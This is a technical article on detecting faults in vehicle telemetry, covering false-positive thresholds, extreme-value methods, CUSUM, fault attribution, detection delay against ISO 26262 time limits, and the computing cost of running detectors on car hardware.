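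Setting the threshold at a quantile of the healthy scores is less fragile. The engineer chooses what share of healthy windows may exceed the threshold, say 1%, and takes the score that 1% of them exceed. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on a detector with two autoencoders, describes this as particularly useful for lopsided or heavy-tailed scores, because it assumes nothing about their distribution. With the common alternative, the mean plus three standard deviations, the share of healthy windows above the threshold depends on the distribution. It is about 0.13% if the scores are normally distributed, but 1.8% if they are exponentially distributed.

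Correia and colleagues also found that many methods described as unsupervised use labelled faults to choose the threshold. The published results for these methods therefore show what a detector could achieve with a threshold that a carmaker may have no way of finding. The team tested a compromise on simulated powertrain data. An expert labels up to ten drives, and the software searches for the threshold that best separates healthy from faulty drives. Even when the simulated expert mislabelled 10 to 30% of the drives, these thresholds worked better than using the highest healthy score as the threshold. In a real fleet, though, ten drives would probably contain no faults.

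### What a false-positive rate means on the road

A detector that scores 10 windows per second scores 36,000 an hour. A false-positive rate of 1% produces 360 wrongly flagged windows an hour, and a rate of 0.01% produces 3.6. Suppose a carmaker will accept one false alarm an hour from a thousand cars on the road. Those cars produce 36 million windows an hour, so the false-positive rate can be at most about 3 in 100 million.

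This problem is worse because faults are rare. If a car has one ten-second fault in 278 hours of driving, then at ten windows per second, 100 of its 10 million windows are anomalous. A detector with 50% recall flags 50 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100,000 healthy windows, so only about one flag in 2,000 marks a real fault.

| False-positive rate per window | False flags per hour in one car | Share of flags that are real, at 50% recall |
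|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 in 100 million | 0.001 | Nearly all |

The last column is generous to the stricter thresholds, because raising a threshold usually lowers recall too.

All these figures are counts of windows, but errors in overlapping windows are not independent. With 100-step windows at stride 1, neighbours share 99 steps, so one odd moment can produce a long run of flags. If false flags come in runs of 50, the 360 flagged windows amount to about seven separate alarms, and the fleet target loosens to about 1.4 in a million. The length of these runs depends on the detector and the driving, so a team has to measure it.

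### Peaks-Over-Threshold

Simple counting needs a great deal of data to reach such low rates. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) note in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* that an earlier method of this kind could not go below a probability of 1/(k + 1) with k training values. AxonAD's vehicle recording supplies about 40,000 training windows, so at 10 windows per second the lowest rate a threshold could target would be about 0.9 false flags an hour. The fleet target would need at least 1,000 hours of healthy driving, and the threshold would then depend on a single window.

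Siffer and colleagues instead extrapolate from the high scores to still higher ones. The statistics they use developed after the North Sea flood of 1953, when Dutch planners needed dikes higher than almost any wave they could expect. The method, Peaks-Over-Threshold, first sets a preliminary threshold t, such as the score that 2% of healthy windows exceed. It then looks only at the excesses, the amounts by which those windows exceed t. For a wide range of score distributions, the excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

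P(X − t > x, given X > t) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and γ the shape of the tail. A positive γ means a heavy tail, in which very high scores remain fairly likely. The software chooses the σ and γ that make the observed excesses most probable. For a desired false-positive rate q, the final threshold is

z = t + (σ/γ) · [(qn/Nₜ)^(−γ) − 1]

where n is the number of healthy windows and Nₜ the number above t. When γ is zero, the formula becomes z = t + σ · ln(Nₜ/(qn)).

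The table shows the threshold for three values of γ, based on an example hour of healthy driving with n = 36,000 and Nₜ = 720, assuming t = 5 and σ = 1.

| γ | Threshold for 1 in 10,000 | Threshold for 3 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 18.4 |
| 0.1 | 12.0 | 33.2 |
| 0.2 | 14.4 | 73.1 |

The uncertainty in γ matters modestly at 1 in 10,000 but far more at the fleet target. Even with 720 independent excesses, a γ of 0.1 would be uncertain by about ±0.08, and overlapping windows provide far fewer independent excesses. *FourStat* describes a variant that keeps only the highest score in each block of windows, which reduces the overlap problem but leaves fewer values to fit.

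*A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019) repeats a recommended range for q of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, which gives 36 to 0.36 false flags an hour in one car. The fleet target is about 300 times stricter than the lower end of this range.

The formula also assumes that scores are independent and keep the same distribution. Driving breaks both assumptions, since an hour of parking manoeuvres produces different scores from an hour on the motorway. Siffer and colleagues offer a streaming version that refits the tail whenever a new score falls between t and z, and another that first subtracts a local average. With refitting, however, a slowly growing fault can produce scores just below z, which the software then includes in the healthy tail, raising the threshold.

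*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) adds two safeguards. It limits threshold changes to 5% per update, and it sets the threshold at an ordinary quantile if fewer than 30 scores lie above t. The paper describes its target probability of 1% as "not a guaranteed false-positive rate".

A team should therefore check the threshold on fresh healthy drives, and again after any software update that changes the signals. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) measures calibration error, the absolute difference between the false-positive rate the user sets and the actual rate. At low rates, the ratio between the two is more informative. A detector set to 0.01% that flags 0.05% has a calibration error of only 0.04 percentage points, but it produces 18 false flags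 an hour instead of 3.6.

### A monitor tested at low false-positive rates

Many detection papers report only measures that cover all thresholds. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) also reports how many anomalies its monitor finds under a strict limit on false alarms. Twice a second, the monitor receives the position, speed and heading of each road user tracked by an automated car's lidar. This input is not telemetry in the sense used here, and the monitor looks for errors in the car's perception of its surroundings, not in the car's own signals.

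A neural network converts each tracked object into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers. During training, the software hides four time steps of an object's track, and the network learns to predict their embeddings. As in AxonAD, a slowly changing copy of the network provides the target embeddings. A conventional outlier detector, fitted to embeddings of normal objects, then checks each new embedding for anomalies.

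The team added an error of about 5 m/s to the speed of test objects at a single time step. The monitor detected 23.4% of the altered objects at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 52.9% at a rate of 5%. Detecting 95% of them required a false-positive rate of 52.8%. The researchers conclude that the monitor still works under a strict limit on false positives.

That depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. The study's 22,094 training and test objects come from at most 5.6 hours of driving, so a 1% false-positive rate would mean at least about 40 false flags an hour. Because half of the test objects were anomalous, 96% of the flags at that rate were correct. If one object in 1,000 were anomalous, only about 2% of the flags would be correct. An engineer who reviews flagged objects later may tolerate false flags better than a driver would.

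The benefit of the embeddings also depends on the outlier detector. The angle-based detector used for the main results found only 1.0% of the altered objects in the raw data at the 1% setting, no better than chance. But a Gaussian mixture model, which describes normal data as several overlapping clusters, found 14.8% in the raw data and 11.4% with the embeddings. The study does not include a simple check of whether an object's speed matches its change in position. A 5 m/s error would produce a mismatch of 2.5 metres over half a second.

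### Waiting for more evidence

A persistence rule raises an alarm only if several windows in a row exceed the threshold. If windows were independent, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce three consecutive false positives about once every 28 hours.

Overlap removes most of this benefit. Suppose that after one false flag, the next window also exceeds the threshold 90% of the time. The 360 false flags an hour then form about 36 runs, averaging ten flags each. Requiring three flags in a row still leaves 29 alarms an hour. Requiring 50 leaves about 0.2, but it adds almost five seconds to the delay and misses any fault whose scores stay high for less time than that. A rule this slow would probably miss the Ford gearbox fault, which reduces wheel speed only briefly.

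Alarms also need a rule for switching off, or a score near the threshold will turn them on and off repeatedly. *Subsystem-oriented condition monitoring for connected vehicles using unlabelled data* (Puttero, Verna and colleagues, 2026) combines persistence with hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for starting and ending an alarm. The software merges reconstruction and forecast errors into a condition indicator for each of four subsystems of an electric vehicle, and lower values mean worse condition. An alarm starts after the indicator has spent a set number of consecutive time steps below the 25% quantile of its early, presumably healthy values. The alarm ends only when the indicator rises above the 35% quantile.

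On public data with one sample every 15 minutes, this produced 0.39 to 0.51 alarms a day per subsystem, each lasting about two hours on average. The researchers consider this manageable. The four subsystems together produced about 1.8 alarms a day, so a thousand vehicles would produce about 1,800 a day. The dataset has no fault labels, so nobody can tell how many of these alarms were false.

Persistence rules discard information because they treat a score just above the threshold the same as a very high one. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations instead. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, applies it to a residual z, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in healthy operation:

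g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm if g(t) > H

A second sum, using −z, detects downward shifts. The allowance k makes the sums shrink towards zero in healthy operation. Klymenko uses k = 0.5 and an alarm limit of H = 8. If a fault shifts the residual by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 per sample and reaches the limit after about 16 samples. A shift of three standard deviations takes about four samples. A single spike of six standard deviations raises the sum from zero to only 5.5, so it does not trigger an alarm by itself.

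Raising the limit H reduces false alarms but increases the detection delay. For independent, normally distributed residuals at ten samples a second, a standard approximation gives one upward false alarm about every half hour with H = 8 and about every 1,600 hours with H = 16. The delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation only doubles, from 1.6 to 3.2 seconds.

Real signals rarely fit this approximation. Klymenko ran a simple CUSUM with H = 8 for comparison, at one sample a second. On simulated process signals it raised 9.6 false alarms an hour, although the approximation predicts about 0.4 for upward and downward shifts combined. On recordings from eight sensors in a water-circulation rig, it raised about 180 an hour. The simulated levels vary slowly, and CUSUM accumulates any lasting difference from its reference value, whether or not a fault caused it. Klymenko's version also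 re-estimated its reference value from only 40 samples after each alarm.

### Which channel is wrong?

Many detectors can list how much each channel contributed to the score. A reconstruction error is a sum of per-channel errors, so the software can rank the channels by their error. Puttero and colleagues do this for the periods when an alarm is active, and present the channels with the largest errors as hints about where to inspect first, not as root causes.

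That caution is sensible because coordination faults can spread the error evenly across channels. In the two-channel example, principal component analysis rebuilds the faulty reading (1.5, −1.5) as (0, 0), and each channel contributes half of the error. From this, an engineer can tell that the channels disagree but not which one is wrong. AxonAD's query mismatch is even harder to assign to a channel because each query mixes all of them.

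A healthy channel can have the largest error. In Dahiya and Gupta's truck-engine study, each sensor's reading helps predict the others, so a wrong intake-pressure reading distorts the predictions for air flow, exhaust-gas recirculation and nitrogen oxides. Those three sensors may then look faulty although their readings are correct.

The proposed remedy is to replace a suspect reading with an estimate and check whether another model's predictions improve. For the pressure sensor, the software might estimate the pressure from engine speed, torque and nitrogen oxides. A second model predicts air flow from speed, torque, pressure and exhaust-gas recirculation. If its prediction is more accurate with the estimated pressure than with the recorded one, that is evidence that the pressure sensor is faulty. The check includes sensors that the estimate doesn't use, which keeps it from simply confirming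 the estimate.

The system then predicts one of five fault types and reports a diagnosis only if its confidence is high enough. It reported a diagnosis for 77.3% of the groups with an injected fault, and 92.1% of those diagnoses had both the right sensor and the right fault type. It also reported a fault in 6.7% of the healthy groups. In a separate fuel calculation, Dahiya and Gupta assume that faults are present in 1% of operating hours. If 1% of groups in service had a fault, only about one diagnosis in ten would be correct.

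Replacement testing barely improved on blaming the sensor with the largest adjusted error. The simpler method gave diagnoses for 78.0% of faulty groups, and 91.8% of those diagnoses were correct. It can blame a healthy sensor, but this risk seldom changed the outcome here, perhaps because the adjustment already allows for predictions that are normally inaccurate. Attribution by principal components did worse, as only 88.8% of its diagnoses were correct and it gave diagnoses for 11.5% of healthy groups.

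Accuracy also varied by fault type. Almost every diagnosis of added noise was correct, but only 63.1% of diagnoses of scaling errors and 65.2% of diagnoses of readings capped at an upper limit were correct. When the researchers injected unfamiliar faults, such as stuck readings or faults in two sensors at once, the system still reported one of its five known types for at least 90% of groups. All the faults were synthetic, and the study did not test gradual wear.

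A separate rule for correcting fuel-flow readings was more cautious. It replaced a reading only if doing so reduced the largest prediction error clearly more than replacing any other sensor's reading would. The rule corrected 7,803 of the 11,591 fuel readings that the faults had changed, or about two thirds, and altered none of the 82,804 unaffected ones.

SHAP is a more general way to identify which inputs contributed to an anomaly score. It calculates how much each input changes a model's output, averaged over different combinations of the other inputs. Vučinić and colleagues used it on single snapshots of about 55 diagnostic signals, after altering groups of signals to imitate problems such as a coolant or fuel-system fault. SHAP ranked all nine altered signals among the ten most influential with the engine off, and 15 of 16 with it running.

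The team averaged the SHAP contributions over all anomalies of the same type, so these figures do not show how well SHAP would explain one alarm in one car. The team also applied SHAP to a second model, a random forest trained to reproduce the detector's decisions, rather than to the detector itself. An explanation is only available for anomalies that the detector finds, and the detector missed 61% of anomalies with the engine off and 26% with it running.

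Supervised models can learn to name the fault directly. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch, 2026) tested this by injecting six classes of fault into a real-time engine simulation connected to control hardware. An automatic check first selected the recordings that violated a requirement. The software then summarised each window in words and numbers, including correlations between channels, and a fine-tuned language model named the fault's location. The best models were right in 81.6% of cases.

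Each answer came with a written justification, but a justification can be plausible even when the location is wrong. *An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach* (Abboush, Ghannoum and Rausch, 2026) instead trained a neural network to name the fault's type and location, and compared four attribution methods for showing which channels the network relied on. Both approaches need labelled examples of every fault they are to name, a requirement that training a detector on healthy data was meant to avoid.

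### A changed process, a failing sensor or corrupted data

Even a correctly flagged channel can be abnormal for different reasons. If the coolant-temperature reading rises by 10 degrees, the engine may be overheating, the sensor may be reading high, or an ECU may be sending a corrupted value. The driver should stop in the first case, whereas the second requires a new sensor and the third a repair to the data path. Klymenko studied this problem for industrial monitoring and proved that data from one channel is sometimes not enough to tell the causes apart.

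The proof starts by writing a reading y as the true value x, plus the sensor's bias b and random noise n:

y = x + b + n

If either x or b rises by 10 while the other stays the same, y rises by 10, with the same noise. The two cases produce exactly the same distribution of readings, so no algorithm that uses only y can distinguish them better than chance, even with a larger neural network or more training data.

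A rate limit can help distinguish a sudden fault from a real change in the vehicle. If a car's speed can change by at most 1 m/s between two samples, a jump of 5 m/s must come from the sensor or the data path, but a jump of 0.5 m/s could be real. Slow drift never exceeds the limit, so separating it from a real trend requires a second channel.

Klymenko's second channel measures how fast the true value, x, changes, so adding up its readings gives an independent estimate of x. If the first sensor drifts, the gap between its reading and this estimate grows in proportion to time. Random noise in the sum grows only with the square root of time, so the drift eventually stands out.

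The accelerometer could provide this second channel for vehicle speed, but the proof assumes that its errors average out to zero. A 1% slope causes an acceleration error of 0.1 m/s², which adds up to a speed error of 6 m/s after a minute. The speed error grows in proportion to time and looks just like drift in the speed sensor, so the comparison would also need a slope estimate.

The software combines CUSUM with several simple checks and waits 40 samples after the first of these triggers. It classifies isolated outliers and exact repeats of earlier segments as data-path corruption, and stuck values, extra noise and impossibly fast steps as instrument faults. It attributes a step to the process if the step is plausible and the level settles. If the level is still moving, the software waits up to 240 samples and then reports the cause as undetermined.

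The method detected 96.3% of 2,942 simulated events of 13 types, with 0.22 false alarms an hour. Using one channel, it identified the correct cause of 91.2% of the detected events. The failures closely match the proof. Of 207 detected sensor drifts, it attributed only 2 to the instrument and 176 to the process, and left 28 undetermined. With the second channel, it correctly identified 198 of 213 drifts, and overall accuracy rose to 99.0%.

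The window length affected accuracy less than the extra channel did. Halving the window from 40 to 20 samples lowered correct attribution from 91.2% to 88.7% and shortened the typical time to a verdict from 43 to 23 seconds. Doubling it from 40 to 80 samples lengthened that time to 83 seconds without improving accuracy.

Klymenko designed both the method and the simulated test, so the results on recorded signals are more informative. When the same kinds of fault were injected into recordings from the water-circulation rig, detection fell to 80.8% and false alarms rose to 3.6 per channel per hour. At that rate, 19 separately monitored channels would produce about 68 false alarms an hour.

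The rig's faults come from an outside source, the Skoltech Anomaly Benchmark, in which experimenters manipulated valves and pumps. The method detected faults in 32 of 33 experiments but raised 46 false alarms an hour. A rolling z-score, which flags readings more than four standard deviations from their recent average, detected faults in all 33 with 11 false alarms an hour, but its median delay was 35 seconds, compared with 15 for the method.

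Some of the 46 may have been technically correct. The software attributed 80 of the 92 false alarms in the labelled files to the process, and Klymenko describes these as level changes in the rig that the benchmark does not label. An operator would still have to deal with each alarm. Klymenko suggests setting a minimum duration for each channel, which would remove short disturbances but lose some of the 20 seconds gained over the z-score.

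## The time from a fault to an alarm

Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. In the water-rig test, Klymenko's method had a median detection delay of 15 seconds. That is fast enough for a worn pump, but a self-driving car that loses its steering in a bend can leave its lane in about one second. Most of the delay is spent waiting for data. Scoring latency, the computing time for one window of data, is easily confused with detection delay but is often thousands of times shorter.

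### The parts of the delay

Suppose a detector receives a sample every Δt seconds, scores a window every k samples, and raises an alarm after p windows in a row score above the threshold. Let n be the number of faulty samples that must arrive before a window's score exceeds the threshold.

| Part of the delay | At most | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first faulty sample | Δt | Sampling rate |
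| Transfer over the bus | b | Bus speed and traffic |
| Wait for enough faulty samples | (n − 1)Δt | The fault, the detector and the threshold |
| Wait for the next scored window | (k − 1)Δt | Stride |
| Persistence rule | (p − 1)kΔt | Stride and number of windows |
| Scoring | c | Model and processor |
| Network trip, if a remote server does the scoring | r | Radio coverage and server load |

The sum is

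D ≤ b + c + r + (n + pk − 1)Δt

This assumes the score stays above the threshold for all p windows. A forecasting detector that adapts to the faulty readings after a few steps may never satisfy the persistence rule.

An engineer chooses Δt, k and p, so those parts of the delay have firm limits. The bus time also has a limit if the designers know every message and how often each ECU sends it. *A Real-time Anomaly-based Intrusion Detection System for Automotive Controller Area Networks*, by D'Andrada, de Araujo-Filho and Campelo, lists the fields of a CAN message, which add up to 108 bits when it carries eight bytes of data. Sending these at 500 kbit/s takes about 0.2 milliseconds, plus a little for extra bits that keep the receivers synchronised. Each higher-priority message sent first adds about the same amount of time.

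The number of samples, n, needed to trigger the alarm has no general limit. A large spike may take one sample and a slow drift may take thousands, while a fault that is too small never triggers the alarm.

### A worked example at 10 and 100 Hz

A detector with AxonAD's window settings uses a 100-step window and averages the query mismatch over the last 10 steps. If it scores every new sample (k = 1) and raises an alarm after three anomalous windows in a row (p = 3), the alarm comes at most n + 2 sampling periods after the fault begins.

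| Faulty samples needed (n) | Longest delay at 10 Hz | Longest delay at 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 s | 0.03 s |
| 10 (the tail is full) | 1.20 s | 0.12 s |
| 50 | 5.20 s | 0.52 s |
| 100 (the window is full) | 10.20 s | 1.02 s |

Bus transfer and scoring add about 0.3 milliseconds to each figure. *Surprised by Attention* reports a scoring latency of 0.069 milliseconds on a laptop, which is 0.006% of the 1.2-second delay. A car's processor might be 100 times slower, but scoring would still take less than 1% of the delay at 10 Hz.

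Sampling ten times faster shortens the delay tenfold in this table, but it gives the detector less context, because a 100-step window now covers one second of driving instead of ten. The detector also scores ten times as many windows an hour, so it raises ten times as many false flags at the same false-positive rate. The persistence rule becomes weaker because a disturbance that lasts 30 milliseconds can now fill three windows. A drift that takes ten seconds to become noticeable still takes ten seconds, since n rises from 100 samples to 1,000.

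### Why a long window can react quickly

Once a car has been running for a while, the window is full of healthy samples. The first faulty sample enters the window immediately, and the delay depends on how many more must arrive before the score triggers an alarm.

Suppose a reconstruction detector averages its error over a 100-step window. Each healthy step has an error of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If each faulty step has an error of 3.2, it raises the average by 0.03, so the score reaches the threshold after 10 faulty steps. With an error of 0.8 per faulty step, it takes 50. With an error of 0.4, the average reaches only 0.4 even when the whole window is faulty, so the detector misses the fault.

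If the detector averages over only the last 10 steps, the first two faults reach the threshold after 1 and 5 steps, but the third still doesn't reach it. A 10-step average also fluctuates more in healthy driving, about three times as much if the errors are independent, so it would need a higher threshold. AxonAD combines both kinds of average.

A full window of delay does occur at start-up. Collecting the 100 samples needed for the first score takes ten seconds at 10 Hz, so a fault that is present when the driver starts the car cannot raise an alarm before then.

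### How much time the vehicle allows

ISO 26262 sets the limit through the fault-tolerant time interval, or FTTI. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A safety mechanism has to detect the fault and complete its reaction within that time:

detection time + reaction time < FTTI

The system may react by switching to a backup controller or reducing torque in a controlled way. If it reacts with a warning light, the reaction time includes the time the driver takes to respond. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* glossary defines a related quantity, the diagnostic test interval, as the time between successive runs of a safety mechanism's tests. For a windowed detector this interval is kΔt. In the worst case, a fault begins just after a test and waits almost kΔt for the next one.

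The standard requires engineers to identify and divide the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) but gives them very little guidance, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins.

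Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, avoided much of that judgement by choosing a geometric limit. In their example, a self-driving car's steering motor stops in a bend. The forces on the tyres straighten the wheels, and the car runs towards the outside of the bend. The FTTI ends when part of the car reaches the centre of the lane marking.

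| Bend radius and speed | FTTI, calculated | FTTI, simulator | Time left to detect and switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 m, 100 km/h | 0.99 s | 1.08 s | 0.49 s |
| 230 m, 80 km/h | 0.91 s | 1.06 s | 0.41 s |
| 88 m, 50 km/h | 0.74 s | 1.03 s | 0.24 s |

The last column is the calculated FTTI minus the half second the car needs to settle once steering returns. The simulator gives longer times mainly because the calculation assumes the wheels straighten instantly. In a 15-metre bend at 20 km/h, where the wheels have much further to turn back, the calculated FTTI was 0.59 seconds and the simulated one was 1.23 seconds.

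The team designed for the shortest time limit, 240 milliseconds. Their prototype runs a second controller in step with the first, and it detected an injected failure and switched to the second controller in less than 10 milliseconds.

At 10 Hz, the detector in the worked example would be too slow for that bend even if one faulty sample were enough, because its persistence rule alone takes 200 of the 240 milliseconds. At 100 Hz, a fault that needs ten samples would leave 120 milliseconds for the switch, but the alarm would come too late for a fault that needs 50 samples.

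These times apply to a car without a driver's hands on the wheel. For steering that assists a driver, Becker, Nasser and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Electric Power Steering System*, would set the FTTI from established empirical data. Where there are none, they say the system should reach a safe state as fast as its technology allows. They also note that some manufacturers consider 300-millisecond watchdog timers to check that the steering software runs in the right order. This is a timer setting, not an FTTI, but it gives an idea of how fast existing checks run.

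Published FTTIs for braking, unintended acceleration and battery faults are hard to find, but simple mechanics gives a sense of scale. A stationary car that lurches forward at 3 m/s² covers one metre in about 0.8 seconds, so a 1.2-second delay would be too long to protect a pedestrian standing one metre ahead. If the brakes fail to respond at 30 m/s, the car travels 36 metres in 1.2 seconds and 3.6 metres in 0.12 seconds.

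A slow fault leaves far more time for detection. Suppose a weak coolant pump lets a battery warm by an extra 0.5 °C a minute, and the battery can tolerate 10 °C more than usual. The fault then takes 20 minutes to become hazardous, and even the 10.2-second delay in the worked example uses less than 1% of that time. Waiting for evidence takes longer than that delay: if the battery has to be 2 °C too warm before the detector can distinguish the fault from a hot day, the wait is four minutes, whatever the sampling rate.

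### Average delay, worst case and queues

A fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI) applies every time the fault occurs, so a short average delay is not enough. If 99 faults raise an alarm after 0.1 seconds and one after 5 seconds, the average is 0.15 seconds. That is within a limit of 0.24 seconds, but the car with the 5-second delay would still leave its lane.

The parts of the delay also vary from one cycle to the next, which engineers call jitter. A message may have to wait for the bus, or another task may occupy the processor when a window is due for processing. A safety calculation needs an upper bound for each part, which measured averages do not provide. Özer and colleagues report the slowest tenth of throughput results as well as the median, but these figures show how speed differs between 22 server recordings, not how long the slowest single window took.

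Special hardware can guarantee a maximum scoring time. D'Andrada and colleagues put an Isolation Forest on a programmable chip that moves down one level of each tree per clock cycle, so scoring takes at most the tree height times the clock period. With up to 14 levels at 20 nanoseconds each, the worst case is 280 nanoseconds. They needed fast scoring because they had only 36 microseconds to block a forged message before its last bits arrived. The detector scores one message at a time, so it has no window to fill, but it cannot check relations between signals in different messages.

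If a detector scores windows more slowly than they arrive, its delay keeps growing. Suppose 100 windows arrive each second and the processor can score only 80, so the queue grows by 20 windows a second. After one minute, 1,200 windows are waiting, and a new one has to wait 15 seconds for its score. After an hour, the wait is 15 minutes. Scoring every second window would prevent the queue, but it would also lengthen the stride and slow the persistence rule. Özer and colleagues make the same point about throughput for a 500 Hz stream, which allows 2 milliseconds per sample.

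Sending the data to a server adds a delay that the carmaker doesn't fully control. *AI-Driven Vehicle Condition Monitoring with Cell-Aware Edge Service Migration* (Kalalas, Mulinka and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a car on a race circuit that had its own 5G network. Computing a result took 15.1 milliseconds on average, not counting the radio link. When the car moved from one radio area to another, the monitoring software had to move to a different server. This took 24.6 seconds on average, or 66.8 seconds with a second program that converted the car's messages. At 100 km/h, a car covers almost 1.9 km in 66.8 seconds. The researchers conclude that the system would need to predict the change of radio area and start moving the software early enough to avoid an interruption.

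### Benchmark scores that look ahead

Accuracy tests can hide the delay completely if they assign each window's score to the window's centre, as the benchmark in *Surprised by Attention* does. With a 100-step window, each score then uses data from up to 49 steps after the time it is assigned to.

Suppose a fault begins at step 1,000 and the first window above the threshold ends at step 1,049. A car would get the alarm 49 steps late, which is 4.9 seconds at 10 Hz. The benchmark assigns the high score to the window's first step, 1,000, so the alarm appears to have no delay. A faster detector can look worse, because a high score from the window ending at step 1,010 is assigned to step 961, before the fault begins, and counts as a false alarm.

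A good AUC-PR or Event-F1 under this alignment is therefore weak evidence that the alarm would arrive in time. A detector that needs a full window of faulty samples and then applies the three-window rule could take up to 102 steps to raise its alarm. A typical fault in the AxonAD recording lasts 108 steps, so it could be nearly over by then.

### Delays measured on powertrain data

*TeVAE* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2024) measured detection delay on a Mercedes-Benz test bench for electric powertrains. Its variational autoencoder works on 128-second windows sampled twice a second. The test included 47 drives with deliberate faults, such as a wrong wheel diameter or reduced cooling, and in 44 of them the fault was present from the start.

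Overlapping windows give several reconstructions of each time step, and the team compared three ways of combining them. Using the last step of each window gave an average delay of 412 seconds, averaging all the reconstructions gave 418, and using the first step gave 517. Recall was between 55% and 58% for all three.

These delays are long partly because the team assigns each missed fault the longest delay possible, up to the end of the drive. Drives lasted 5 to 30 minutes. If the delays for missed faults averaged 15 minutes, they would account for about 387 of the 418 seconds, and the detector would have taken about 55 seconds on average to find the other faults.

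The measure also compares the labelled start with the position of the first flagged time step, but the score for that step may not be available until later. Averaging all the windows that contain a step means waiting almost 128 seconds for the last of them, so a live system could be up to two minutes slower than the reported 418 seconds. Using only the last step of each window avoids this wait. With or without it, the delay may be acceptable on a test bench, where the aim is to find a problem before the next test begins.

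Delay also has to be judged alongside false alarms. Training the detector on one hour of data instead of 512 reduced the average delay from 418 to 321 seconds, but the threshold was so low that only 11% of the alarms were correct, compared with 92% with 512 hours.

The results were worse in *PATH* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2024), which simulated drives of an electric car with faults such as disabled regenerative braking and a weaker coolant pump. With thresholds chosen without labels, seven neural detectors found only 1 to 3% of the faults. Their average delays were 990 to 995 seconds, almost entirely because each missed fault counts as a delay equal to its full length. Even with the best possible threshold, which requires labels, TeVAE found half the faults and had an average delay of 676 seconds. Another detector was faster, at 635 seconds, but only 7% of its alarms were correct.

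*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes a variant that caps each delay at a maximum tolerable value. The average can then depend mostly on the cap. If a detector finds nine faults in one second each and misses the tenth, the average is 1.9 seconds with a cap of 10 seconds and 100.9 seconds with a cap of 1,000. For faults with a known FTTI, the share detected early enough to leave time for the reaction would be a more useful measure, reported with the number of false alarms per hour.

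## The computing cost of scoring and fitting

On a laptop, scoring a window takes up a tiny share of the detection delay. A car's processors are slower and also run other software, so a detector that is fast enough on a laptop may be too slow in a car. Fitting the detector to nominal data also takes computing, and has to be repeated when the vehicle's normal behaviour changes. For a large fleet, fitting can need far more computing than scoring.

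### Where the detector can run

The ECU that reads a sensor has the most detailed data from it. The Camry's engine ECU, for example, reads the pedal 500 times a second but sends only some of these values to other ECUs. However, an ECU has limited memory and processing power for running a detector. Benmachiche, Rais and Slimi (2025) write in *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection* that embedded devices usually have less than 100 KB of memory available. *OpTC* (2024), which describes software for running neural networks on AURIX car chips, uses a chip that runs at 300 MHz. The laptop in the Mercedes-Benz tests runs at about 4 GHz.

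The detector also has to share the processor with control tasks, which have priority, so it has to wait when the ECU is busiest. If scoring a window takes 6 milliseconds, scoring ten windows a second uses 6% of one processor core, and scoring a hundred uses 60%. Özer and colleagues note that a detector in a car often has limited memory bandwidth and a single thread, which runs one sequence of instructions at a time.

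A gateway passes messages between the car's networks, so it can compare signals from ECUs on different buses. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2026) describes two intrusion detectors built on a chip that could serve as a gateway. The chip combines ordinary processor cores with programmable logic, circuits that an engineer can configure for a particular task. The detectors run in the logic and leave the cores free for the ECU's normal functions. A central vehicle computer has more memory and faster cores, but shares them among many other functions.

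The carmaker's servers (the backend) have the most computing power and can compare vehicles with one another, but the cars must send them the data. Nineteen channels sampled at 100 Hz, with four bytes per value, produce about 27 MB an hour before compression. At that rate, a million cars that each drive an hour a day would send about 27 terabytes daily.

The connection and the servers can also fail. Kalalas and colleagues needed 25 to 67 seconds to move their monitoring software when the car changed radio area. *An Availability Management Framework for Microservice-Based Safety-Critical CIoT Systems* (Siddiqui and Khendek, 2026) examines crashes in the server software of a remote-driving test system. Restarting a failed program interrupted the service for several seconds. Repeated crashes interrupted it for tens of seconds because the management software waits longer before each restart.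 Siddiqui and Khendek's remedy is to start a standby copy and switch to it before the failing program stops. Backend scoring is therefore much better suited to detecting a worn pump than a steering fault.

Benmachiche and colleagues favour a combination in which a lightweight detector screens every window and a more computationally intensive one runs only on the windows it flags. If the first detector flags 1% of windows, the second processes only that 1%. But the pair can find only the faults that the first detector flags. HBOS does not model relations between channels, so using it as the screen would discard the coordination faults that the second detector is meant to find.

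### How ECoLAD shrinks a detector

Özer and colleagues designed ECoLAD to reject detectors that are too slow before anyone spends time integrating them into a car. ECoLAD runs each detector at four tiers, each with less computing power and a smaller model than the one before. A factor s sets the size of the model. The last three columns show how s changes a forest of 100 trees, a network layer 128 numbers wide and a window of 100 steps.

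| Tier | Processor threads | s | Trees | Layer width | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
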